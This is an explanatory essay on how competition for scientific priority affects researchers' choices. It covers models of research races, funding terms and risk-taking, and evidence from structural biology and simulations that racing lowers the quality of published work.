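Jin-Soo Kim, whose paper had scooped another team's, described a similar fear in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, writing that being scooped can "possibly ruin your career". The scooped team still published its paper, in *PLOS Biology*. *Strength in numbers* (2020), an editorial in *Nature Communications*, noted that people can overestimate the long-term penalty. Hill told Kellogg Insight, for *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably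 not".

A researcher deciding whether to hurry acts on the loss she expects. In the hypothetical race between two laboratories that could check a result or skip the check, the measured split of 56 to 44 between first and second place makes the two choices almost equally good. The split that respondents expected, about 71 to 29, makes skipping the check clearly better. Hill and Stein's separate study of quality suggests that competition does make teams rush.

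### Other fields

Structural biology may be a poor guide to other sciences. Two solutions of the same protein are close substitutes, so the premium for coming first may be larger there than in economics, where papers on the same question differ more. It may be smaller than in pure mathematics, because a second experiment confirms the first, while a second proof may add little. Structural biologists are also secretive: in the survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never share their findings before journal publication. In fields where researchers post drafts early, rivals may learn of competing work in time to change course, and journals may have less influence on who gets credit.

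Studies in other fields measure somewhat different things. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) found that the earliest papers in some research areas gain a strong citation advantage, while other areas show none. This is an advantage over later work on the same subject, not over a rival with the same result. According to Hill and Stein, Thompson and Kuhn (2020) found that winners of patent races went on to innovate more than losers, but a patent brings a legal monopoly as well as recognition.

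*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) uses citation patterns to find simultaneous discoveries across science, and lists 18,417 papers that may be part of one. A check of 80 candidates with more than 300 citations each confirmed 64, of which 34 were discoveries by independent teams. The other 30 were cases where the same scientists had spread one discovery over several papers. This method could help to measure the loss from coming second in more fields, but a sample of heavily cited papers would miss scientists who came second and were ignored.

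## Does racing push researchers towards riskier projects or safer ones?

A scientist who fears losing a race can choose a small problem that she is almost sure to finish, or gamble on an unusual approach that might put her far ahead. Economic models of research races tend to predict gambling, but studies of what scientists work on tend to find caution. In both, risk means the chance that a project fails and wastes the team's time and money, not the chance that it injures people outside the team.

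### Two teams and one prize

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two teams working on the same problem. Each team chooses a project, and the value of its result depends partly on luck. That value can stand for the quality of a new product or for how early the team finishes. Society benefits only from the better result, because nobody needs the second-best way of making something. The team with the better result receives that result's full value, and the other team gets nothing.

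Dasgupta and Maskin assumed away several familiar reasons why research goes wrong. Their teams don't mind risk for its own sake, everyone can see how hard each team works, and the number of teams is fixed. Any remaining waste comes from a conflict of interest, because society wants a good result from any team, while the teams care a great deal about who produces it.

They found that the teams usually spend more, and often take more project risk, than is best for society after counting what the projects cost, and that the teams choose projects that are too alike.

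### The gamble in numbers

In Dasgupta and Maskin's example of excessive risk, each team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. One team could switch to a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. The average is 4.5 either way, but very good and very bad results both become more likely, so the switch is a mean-preserving spread.

| | Neither team switches | One team switches | Both teams switch |
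| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First team's expected reward | 2.33 | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| Second team's expected reward | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| Society's expected best result | 4.67 | 4.89 | 5.00 |

The team that switches still wins half the time, and its winning results now average 5.22 instead of 4.67. Its worst results do it no extra harm, because a losing team gets nothing however badly it loses. Its rival also wins half the time, but with poorer results than before. A result of 5 used to guarantee the rival a win and may now lose to a 5.5. The rival can now sometimes win with a 4, but a 4 is worth less than a 5, so it loses more at the top of its range than it gains at the bottom.

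Society gains .22 from the switch, because it can use the better result and ignore the worse one. If the wider project cost no more than the narrow one, society would do best if both teams chose it. Dasgupta and Maskin assumed, however, that unusual projects cost more. The team that switches gains .28, .06 of which its rival loses. If the wider project costs an extra .25, one team will switch and gain .03 overall, while society loses .03.

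| Extra cost of the wider project | Teams that switch | Best number for society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below .11 | 2 | 2 |
| .11 to .22 | 2 | 1 |
| .22 to .28 | 1 | 0 |
| Above .28 | 0 | 0 |

The teams take too much risk only in the two middle rows. Even there, society loses at most about .11, or roughly 2% of the value of the best result. Most of the risk that the race encourages in this example benefits society.

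### When a racer is too cautious

Dasgupta and Maskin proved that teams take too much risk if the rival's good results are common enough. Let *f*(*x*) measure how likely the rival is to get a result close to *x*. Their condition is 1 + (*x*/*f*)(d*f*/d*x*) > 0, which means that *x* times *f*(*x*) increases with *x*. Results spread evenly from 4 to 5 meet this condition because *f* is constant over that range. Results that are usually poor and very occasionally good do not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so teams may still take too much risk when it fails.

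Researchers may also take too little risk. Suppose the team with the better result wins a reward equal to that result's value, and a rival has a 90% chance of a result worth 1 and a 10% chance of one worth 3. A team that is certain to produce a result worth 2 wins 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 1.80. For the same cost, it could choose a project with equal chances of a result worth 0.5 or 3.5, but its expected reward would fall to 1.75, so it refuses. The riskier project would have raised the expected value of the best result from 2.10 to 2.35. A team with a comfortable lead therefore has a reason to protect it, even when a gamble would be better for society.

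A team that is behind has the opposite incentive. If its rival is sure to produce a 5, a guaranteed 4 earns it nothing, so almost any gamble that might produce a 6 is better.

### Spending and similarity

The race can distort spending much more than it distorts risk-taking. In the earlier example, two teams each produce a result between 4 and 5. If one of them pays to raise its range to between 4.5 and 5.5, society's expected best result rises by only .35, because the rival would often have produced something nearly as good. The team's own expected reward rises by 2.08, because it now wins seven times in eight. It would therefore pay up to 2.08 for an improvement worth .35 to society. The rival has almost as much reason to pay. If the improvement costs 1 and both teams buy it, each team's expected reward, net of that cost, falls from 2.33 to 1.58.

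Another invented example shows why the projects are too alike. Two teams are after the same discovery, and the standard method has a 50% chance of working. If both teams use it, they succeed or fail together, so each expects a quarter of the prize. One of them could try an unrelated method with a 30% chance of working, but it would then expect 22.5% of the prize, so it stays with the standard method. Switching would raise the chance that somebody succeeds from 50% to 65%, but the other team would get the benefit, because it would sometimes be the only one to succeed.

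Dasgupta and Maskin thought this was probably their most important finding, and concluded that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". The finding also complicates the prediction that racing teams gamble. The unrelated method in the example is unlikely to succeed, so a team that avoids it is avoiding a risky project. A race can make teams favour a wide spread of results within an approach and still keep them away from the approaches most likely to fail.

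### Crowding into good problems

Researchers also choose which problem to work on. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled scientists who can either continue their ordinary work or join a race to solve a problem that everyone considers important. A scientist who joins must first spend time or other resources preparing, for example by learning a technique, and must put her other work on hold until the race is over. Her chance of winning depends on her "scientific capital", which covers her ability, equipment, money and contacts.

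In their example, three scholars of prehistoric language consider racing to decode symbols found in an Australian cave. The solution is worth 20 to the winner, and entering costs 4. Alice has 10 units of scientific capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. With these numbers, the racers together give up other work worth 5 however many enter, because a larger group finishes sooner. That leaves 15, which the racers can expect to divide in proportion to their capital.

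If Alice and Bob both enter, she expects 6 after subtracting her entry cost and he expects 1. Carol stays out because she would expect to lose .84. Alice would have expected 11 working alone, so Bob's entry reduces her expected payoff by 5, of which 4 covers his entry cost and 1 is his expected gain. His entry also cuts the expected time to a solution by a third. That may be well worth it if they are looking for the cause of an epidemic, but not if they are studying cave symbols.

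Bob joins the race and Carol continues her ordinary work. Carol could instead race against Alice while Bob stays out, although Bergstrom and colleagues consider that less plausible. They also found that letting scientists publish partial results can slow the final solution, because some may collect the credit for the easy stages and then leave.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, asked how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves between problems. In their simplest example, two researchers choose between two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 15 and the other 10. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two researchers on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects half of .75 × 15, or about 5.6. Either would expect only 5 from the other problem, so neither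 switches. Their expected total is 11.25, compared with 12.5 if they had split up.

The waste can grow over time. A researcher who hurries to solve the best open problem leaves poorer ones for everyone later, and the others who were working on it must spend effort switching to something else. Hopenhayn and Squintani concluded that good problems get solved too soon and that the losses can be large. Their model applies most directly to firms competing for patents, although they think academics also crowd onto the same problems.

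Crowded research areas are not necessarily risky. Researchers in this model go where the expected return on their time is highest. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that a "hot" area may consist of small improvements in a fertile field. A valuable problem that almost nobody can solve may attract few people.

### The pull of small variations

In *Maximizing the value of science* (2011), the economist Michael Mandler gave a reason why scientists might make too many small improvements even without a race. He assumed that no two scientists attempt the same project, that each takes the available project with the highest expected value, and that the results become public at once.

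Suppose that every project in an existing field is worth 1, while the projects in a new field are either all worth 4 or all worth −4, with equal odds. (A negative value means that the work is worth less than the average new field, not necessarily that it does harm.) The expected value of a project in the new field is 0, so a scientist who undertakes a single project will choose the existing field. Over ten projects, staying there yields 10. Starting the new field yields 0 on average from the first project, but later scientists can then continue if the field is good and go back if it is bad. Each of the other nine projects is therefore worth 2.5 on average, for a total of 22.5.

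The new field is valuable to society because it is risky. If its projects were certain to be worth 0, nobody would gain from starting it. But the scientist who starts the field bears the whole burden, and most of the benefit goes to the scientists who come later.

In Mandler's model, secrecy can also encourage scientists to start new fields. A scientist who could complete two projects before others learned what she had found would expect 2.5 from starting the new field and 2 from staying in the old one. The priority rule instead encourages her to publish the first result quickly, and rivals can then take the follow-up work. Starting the field becomes more attractive if she earns credit whenever others build on it. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mandler warned that scientists who pursue citations may then start too many wild projects and avoid important ones that lead to no further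 work.

His historical example is a group of Soviet physicists, isolated from the West in the 1960s, who kept working on theories of gauge fields after most particle physicists had turned to a fashionable alternative. Gauge theories now describe three of the fundamental forces. The case fits the model, but one success is weak evidence about isolation in general, since isolated groups that pursued bad ideas would be easy to forget.

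### What scientists choose

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) measured the choice between familiar and unfamiliar work in biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million article abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked if the same article dealt with both. An article might repeat an existing link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that was new to the literature.

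From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, although the number of possible new links for every known one grew from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008.

Articles that took less familiar routes received more citations on average. They also varied more, so many received little attention.

| Type of article | Average citations | Chance of publication needed to match a repeat |
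| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | – |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat's chance |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat's chance |

The last column shows how often an unfamiliar project must succeed to earn as many expected citations as a repeat. Foster and colleagues doubted that unfamiliar projects succeed that often, so they concluded that a scientist who wants only citations should usually choose a repeat. But they had no record of failed projects, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of how often unfamiliar projects fail.

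The 85.8% figure also measures caution only indirectly. Research on two chemicals that have appeared together before may still produce surprising results, and the data leave out risky projects that never led to an article. The steady shares are better evidence of caution because they suggest that scientists did not respond much as new opportunities multiplied.

Some scientists do take risks. Articles by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other articles did. Foster and colleagues suggested that the hope of extraordinary recognition explains why scientists take more risk than citations alone would justify. Because prize winners are the risk-takers who succeeded, their careers can't show whether the risk was worth taking.

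Recognition for novel work also comes late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with less impact than expected and are less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in the first years after publication. The study covered more than a million articles published in 2001 and used a rough measure of novelty, counting a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Even so, a scientist who needs a job or a grant within a few years has less reason to do novel work if the credit will come later.

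### How funding terms change the choice

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would probably lose his funding if it failed. By 1984 it was working, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

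Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (*Incentives and Creativity*, 2009) treat this story as an exception and ask whether different funding terms would produce more such gambles. They compare two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. A standard NIH grant (R01) pays for a specified project for three to five years, and may not be renewed if the scientist has little to show for it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people rather than projects, appoints them for five years, and usually renews them at least once. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years.

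Scientists with Hughes appointments were already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Hughes scientists also changed topics more often and worked on newer ones.

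They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier projects, but total output rose by about the same proportion, so flops did not become a larger share of the work. The change of topics is stronger evidence of risk-taking. Hughes appointments also bring money and prestige, which may account for part of the gain. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

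The NIH seems to penalize risky research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 R01 and similar grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Papers were extreme hits or flops | 9.5 |
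| Papers disrupted earlier work | 11.1 |
| Scientist moved away from her own earlier topics | 6.9 |
| Topics differed from those of others in the field | 4.0 |

These falls are large, given that a little under half of the safest grants were renewed. The penalty was greater for novices and in newer areas of research. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no data on applications that the NIH rejected at the start, so they think the full penalty is larger.

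Some penalty for risk may be sensible. Scientists can be too optimistic about their own ideas, and a funder who declines to renew a grant that produced nothing may be judging the result rather than the decision to take the risk. But among renewed grants, patents cited the papers from riskier projects more often, which suggests the NIH may have been too strict.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novel work was more likely to win renewal. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which evaluators randomly assigned to research proposals gave highly novel ones lower scores. The two findings may be compatible, because reviewers deciding on a renewal already have some results to judge. Novelty is also different from project risk. For example, a laboratory that applies a reliable new instrument to a fresh set of samples does novel work with little chance of failure.

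### Why hard work and risk-taking conflict

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, asked why scientists don't reward risk more generously, given that they largely decide among themselves what deserves credit. They argue that when a project fails, the wider community usually can't tell whether the scientist tried something difficult or did very little.

Suppose a scientist must choose between a safe project with a 90% chance of producing a paper worth 10 and a risky project with a 40% chance of producing a paper worth 30. The risky project is better for science because its expected value is 12, compared with 9 for the safe one. Suppose also that the community pays her what each paper is worth, and that her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, so each extra unit of pay matters less than the one before. Her expected satisfaction is 2.85 from the safe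 project and 2.19 from the risky one, so she chooses the safe one.

If the community could see that she had worked hard on the risky project, it could give her 12 whether or not she succeeded. Her satisfaction would be 3.46, and both she and science would be better off. But if the community can't see her effort, she would get the guaranteed 12 even if she did nothing.

A planner who cared only about discoveries could cut the pay for a safe paper to 5. The safe project would then give scientists a satisfaction of 2.01, so they would choose the risky one. The value to science would be 12, but scientists' satisfaction would fall from 2.85 to 2.19. Since scientists set most of the terms themselves, they have little reason to adopt the planner's scheme.

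In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the scheme that scientists prefer produces about 19% less science than the planner's. They proved that the preferred scheme discourages risk if effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. They expect this to hold more widely but have not proved it. The model also gives each scientist a single project, whereas many real scientists balance risky projects with safe ones.

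Caution could also spread even if no researcher calculates that safer projects will earn more credit. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates styles of research that spread or die out according to the credit they earn. Risk-taking was more likely to take over when successful risky work earned a larger reward. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, laboratories that attempt them will earn less credit, and fewer laboratories will take risks.

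### Choosing a race and running it

Gross and Bergstrom's scientists dislike the risk of having nothing to show for their work, while Dasgupta and Maskin's teams don't mind it. That difference explains less of the conflict between the two models than it seems to. Suppose the two teams with results between 4 and 5 also value pay by its square root. One of them still gains by switching to the range from 3 to 6, because it wins just as often and gets more on average when it wins. It already had an even chance of getting nothing before it switched.

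Caution about pay makes a team less willing to race. Each team's expected reward from the race is 2.33, but a team this cautious would prefer a guaranteed reward of about 1.2. A cautious scientist may therefore avoid races when she can, and gamble within one if she can't. Most of the evidence that scientists are cautious concerns which topics they choose or which grants they keep. None of these studies observed how teams in the same race chose between a steady approach and a gamble, so they do not contradict Dasgupta and Maskin on that point.

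The prediction of too much risk is also fragile because it holds only if the winner gets more than about 83% of the credit. Hill and Stein found that citations divide 56% to 44%. If the better team in the example got 56% of the credit and the other team 44%, the team that switched would gain .13 and society would gain .22, so the team would turn down some gambles that would benefit society. The measured split comes from teams with almost identical results, though, and a much better result might win a larger share.

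The winner must also receive most of what the result is worth to society. If only the winner is rewarded but the reward is less than about 80% of that value, racers again take too little risk. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that society's return on innovation is about twice the innovator's. Scientific credit and social value have no common unit, so nobody can say exactly what share of a result's value a citation or a prize represents. A company that expects to dominate a market and can survive a failure fits Dasgupta and Maskin's assumptions better than a young scientist who needs her grant renewed.

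The effect of competition also depends on where the rivals are. Azoulay and Greenblatt contrast two medical projects. When Genentech and the University of California, San Francisco raced to make human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s, the basic techniques already existed, so the main risks were practical difficulties and a rival finishing first. Early research on using the immune system against cancer was much less likely to work but had fewer competitors. A scientist who left a crowded field like insulin for a less crowded one like cancer immunotherapy would have accepted more project risk to escape the race. In the cave example, the race is for the difficult problem, so Carol, the least established of the three scholars, escapes it by staying with her safer, ordinary work.

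## Does racing make research less careful?

Charles Darwin was worried about error risk when he complained that crediting a species to whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In the invented race between two laboratories, both skipped a month of checking when the priority premium was large enough. Real carelessness is harder to detect, because outsiders rarely know how long a team worked on a paper or how well. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured both in structural biology, where they had also measured the loss from being scooped.

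### Choosing when to stop

Hill and Stein start with a model in which two scientists independently have the same idea, and each chooses a maturation time, *m*, to work on it before publishing. The project's value is its potential, *P*, multiplied by its quality, *Q*. Potential is what a perfect version of the result would be worth, and quality is the share of that potential the scientist achieves. Quality grows with *m*, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The first scientist to publish earns a share θ₁ of the project's value, and the second earns a smaller share, θ₂.

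Neither scientist can see whether the other has started. Each chooses *m* to make this product as large as possible:

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

Here π is her chance of finishing first, and *r* measures how quickly credit loses value to her with delay. Spending more time raises the quality of her work, but it delays the credit and makes her more likely to get only the second team's share.

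Let *g* be the chance that a rival has started, and suppose the rival is equally likely to have started at any moment up to Δ years before or after her. If both work equally long, a rival who has started is as likely to finish first as second, so π = 1 − *g*/2. Each extra year of work would lower π at a rate of *g*/(2Δ). The best *m* is then the one at which

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(θ₁ − θ₂) / (Δ[(2 − *g*)θ₁ + *g*θ₂])

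The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more time. The right side is what she loses by taking that time, first through delay and then through the greater chance of being scooped. She stops sooner if a rival is more likely or if the first team's share is much larger than the second's. She also stops sooner if Δ is small, because the two teams then probably started close together and a short delay can easily change who wins.

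The potential *P* does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Potential alone therefore gives a scientist no reason to hurry, but it does attract rivals. Before she can start a project, she has to invest time and money, for example in growing a protein crystal. The more she invests, the more likely she is to succeed, and a project with more potential justifies a larger investment. Her rival makes the same calculation, so each expects the other to be in the race, and both stop early. Hill and Stein conclude that scientists will finish their most promising projects the fastest and with the lowest quality.

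To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose that quality is 1 − e^(−*m*), *r* is 10% a year and Δ is one year, with *m* measured in years. In the middle column of the table, the runner-up gets 79% of the winner's credit, as in Hill and Stein's citation data. In the last column she gets 41%, the share that the structural biologists they surveyed expected.

| Chance that a rival has started | Runner-up gets 79% | Runner-up gets 41% |
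| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.4 years, quality .91 | 2.4 years, quality .91 |
| 50% | 2.0 years, quality .87 | 1.5 years, quality .79 |
| 100% | 1.7 years, quality .82 | 1.1 years, quality .66 |

With these numbers, the fear of being scooped does more damage than the measured loss would justify.

Hill and Stein built on a model from *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), in which researchers have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let them mature. In their model, making researchers better at discovering ideas and making them better at developing ideas have contrasting effects on quality. In the example, if researchers find ideas more easily, a rival is more likely to have started, and quality falls as it does down each column. If they instead develop ideas twice as fast, quality rises from .87 to .93 in the 79% column when the chance of a rival is 50%.

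Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that when researchers differ in ability, those who discover ideas faster let them mature for longer. Presumably a slow researcher who has just had an idea has more reason to fear that her rival already had it. Researchers who discover ideas faster are therefore not necessarily less careful.

### Promising proteins

To test their model, Hill and Stein needed to estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in papers' citation rankings. They applied it to 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive.

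They measured maturation time from the day a team collected its x-ray data to the day it deposited the structure. They combined three measures of quality: how detailed the x-ray data was, how well the finished model fitted data the team had set aside, and how many parts of the protein chain bent at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists can't overstate the quality of their own work.

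Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, an increase of more than 60% on a base of about 6%. Teams finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, against a typical time of 1.8 years, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure scored worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

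Careless scientists might prefer famous proteins, which could explain the gap in quality, so Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist. The gap in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, while the gap in time was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Large proteins usually are, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size, and the estimated gap in quality fell by only about 10%.

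Structural biologists already knew that structures in the most prestigious journals tend to be worse than those in specialist journals. One possible reason is that reviewers for a general journal are less able to judge a structure. Hill and Stein found a similar gap between promising and unpromising proteins within the same journal, so differences between journals' reviewers can't be the whole explanation.

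### Scientists with less reason to race

Proteins can be difficult for reasons other than size, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins but cared less about being first. They used structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded consortia that try to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible, making related proteins easier for others to solve. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

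Genomics groups and ordinary laboratories solved unpromising proteins about equally well. As a protein's potential rose, quality fell for both, but it fell much further in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two declines to competition. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, that difference is about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and just over four months of working time. The genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones.

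The quality of the genomics groups' own structures fell by about 0.26 standard deviations over the same range. Hill and Stein suggest two reasons. Promising proteins may be harder to solve for reasons other than size, in which case the 0.4 is the right estimate of the effect of competition. Or the genomics groups may care a little about priority, in which case the true effect is larger. Hill and Stein therefore call their estimate a conservative lower bound. This assumes that the genomics groups had no other advantage in solving important proteins. But they had more authors per structure, for example, and extra people may help most on those proteins.

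The maturation times are weaker evidence than the quality scores. The genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, largely because they rarely wrote a paper first, so much of an ordinary laboratory's maturation time may have gone into writing rather than checking. The measure also leaves out the months a team spends growing a crystal, which directly affect quality.

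In Hill and Stein's most direct comparison, however, teams in recorded races finished about five months sooner than other teams, and their structures were almost exactly as good. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry because of the rivals they fear, and that recorded races are a poor guide to those fears, since a team may worry for a year about a rival who doesn't exist.

Hill and Stein tried to get around this problem by comparing human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more interest because they may lead to medicines, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Teams finished the human structures about two months sooner, and their quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower, although the proteins were if anything slightly simpler. But if a 3.3-point rise in the chance of a race lowers quality by 0.2, going from no chance of a race to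 a certain one would lower it by about seven standard deviations. That is implausible, and Hill and Stein point out that nothing in their data changes that much. Probably either the fear of a race rises far more than the recorded chance of one, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they assigned the level of competition at random, so that it didn't depend on the protein. They sent a survey to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete replies. Each respondent imagined a project with promising preliminary results. Some read that there was less than a 10% chance that another team was working on something very similar, and others that the chance was more than 90%.

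Respondents who expected no rival said they would take 17 months to finish, while those who expected one said 11 months. They also chose which of six kinds of checking they would do, such as repeating the main experiment or reviewing the code. The threat of a rival lowered the average score on this list by only 3.4%, but the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones, which are probably the most important checks.

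Skipped checks alone are unlikely to explain the six months saved. Respondents may have meant that they would put other projects aside and work harder on this one, which would fit the effort argument for the priority rule. They may also have meant that they would do the same checks less thoroughly, which yes, maybe and no answers can't show. Scientists may also be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners, so the true effect on care could be larger.

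Respondents thought a rival was more likely when a project seemed more important, putting the chance at 72% for a project likely to reach a leading journal and 57% for one headed to a specialist journal. Both figures are far above the share of structures that end up in recorded races.

Hill and Stein sent the same survey to scientists in nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. They received 8,237 complete replies from nearly 100,000 invitations across all the fields. In every field, respondents said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival, and in almost every field they said they would do fewer checks. Structural biologists were unusual in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals. They have a clear list of unsolved proteins and broadly agree about which ones matter. In fields where scientists disagree about what is promising, the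 best projects may attract fewer rivals, so Hill and Stein expect racing to reduce the quality of important work by less.

### Repairing rushed work

The harm from a rushed result depends partly on how people use it. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more precision. A published rule of thumb for drug design sets cutoffs for the detail of the data and the fit of the model. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed the cutoff for detail, and about 45% missed the one for fit. Hill and Stein found that drugs target proteins with precise structures more often, and that the number of drugs drops off near the cutoffs. Part of this link may exist because a company that already wants to target a protein has a reason to pay for a better structure of it.

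Other scientists often solve the same protein's structure again. When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure with the best version anyone later deposited, they recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. They consider the repeated work the main long-run harm.

How much rushing harms research depends on whether scientists can add to the rushed work or have to start again. In the late 1950s the ornithologist Charles Sibley began collecting egg samples from as many birds as he could, and in 1960 he published a survey of more than 700 species. If he had hurried and covered only half of them, somebody could have added the rest without repeating his work. But a structural biologist who wants to improve a blurred structure usually has to grow a new crystal, collect new data and build a new model.

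Medical trials can be just as hard to repair. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers received half doses by mistake. Correcting the trial would have meant recruiting new volunteers. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure probably caused the error, although the pandemic would have created that pressure even without a reward for finishing first.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work on protein structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming that repeating a typical structure costs $120,000. At that price, the range corresponds to about 19,000 to 55,000 repeated structures, so most of the uncertainty is about how many repeats racing caused. Their abstract gives a wider range, from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, because the price is also uncertain. If both ranges assume the same numbers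 of repeats, the wider one implies a price of between about $78,000 and $160,000 per structure.

The total is reliable only if scientists repeated these structures because the first ones were poor. A team may solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug attaches to it.

### Smaller samples

In many fields, the easiest way to finish sooner is to collect less data. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a community in which scientists compete to be first and the most successful habits spread. Over time, sample sizes shrank, so the average study became less informative and its results less reliable. As with cautious choices of topic, this can happen without anyone deciding to be careless.

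Small samples can produce publishable results faster, but a larger share of those results can be false. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of the ideas scientists test are true and that journals publish only positive results. A study of 20 people takes two months and detects a true effect 40% of the time. A study of 60 people takes six months and detects it 80% of the time. Either study will wrongly find an effect for 5% of the false ideas. About 11% of the positive results from small studies will then be false, compared with 6% for large ones.

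If each study also takes a month to set up, a scientist who runs small studies gets 0.9 positive results a year, and one who runs large studies gets 0.73. The small studies are less reliable but earn more credit, even when there is no risk of being scooped.

Tiokhin and colleagues found that longer set-up times weaken the incentive to run small studies. In the example, if setting up a study takes four months instead of one, small studies yield 0.45 positive results a year and large ones 0.51. When every study takes a long time to set up, it makes sense to do each one properly. The researchers therefore suggest that asking scientists to register their plans in advance may improve research partly because it adds work before a study begins.

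They also found that larger rewards for coming second can make large studies the better choice. Suppose the four extra months a large study takes bring a 20% chance of being scooped. If the runner-up gets nothing, large studies yield the equivalent of 0.41 first places a year, and small studies are again the better choice. If the runner-up gets 79% of the winner's credit, large studies yield 0.49 and remain the better choice. Some journals now publish scooped papers for this reason.

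Two reforms that sound sensible could make research less careful. Faster journal decisions shorten the fixed delay in publishing each study, so scientists can run more small studies. Large rewards for negative results also led the simulated scientists to use smaller samples. In the example, a scientist can complete two small studies a year or 1.2 large ones. If negative results were rewarded as much as positive ones, she would be rewarded for every study and would gain more by running small ones. Small studies would miss real effects more often, so their negative results would be less useful to other scientists.

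These results come from simulated scientists, and they show the direction of an incentive's effect but not its size. A journal could avoid the trap, for instance, by rewarding negative results only when the sample is large.

### Guessing the colour of tiles

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested the effect of priority on people by having 260 Arizona State University students play a computer game. Each player saw a grid of 25 hidden tiles, each yellow or blue. She uncovered tiles one at a time and could guess the more common colour at any point. A correct guess earned her a point, worth 15 cents, and an incorrect guess lost her one.

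The game rewarded both speed and care. A player who had uncovered six yellow tiles and one blue could guess yellow and move on to the next grid. If every arrangement of the hidden tiles is equally likely, she would be right 88% of the time. Uncovering more tiles would improve her odds but leave less time for other grids.

Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of a student who had played alone, and scored nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly. The students who competed uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than those who played alone and were about 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly.

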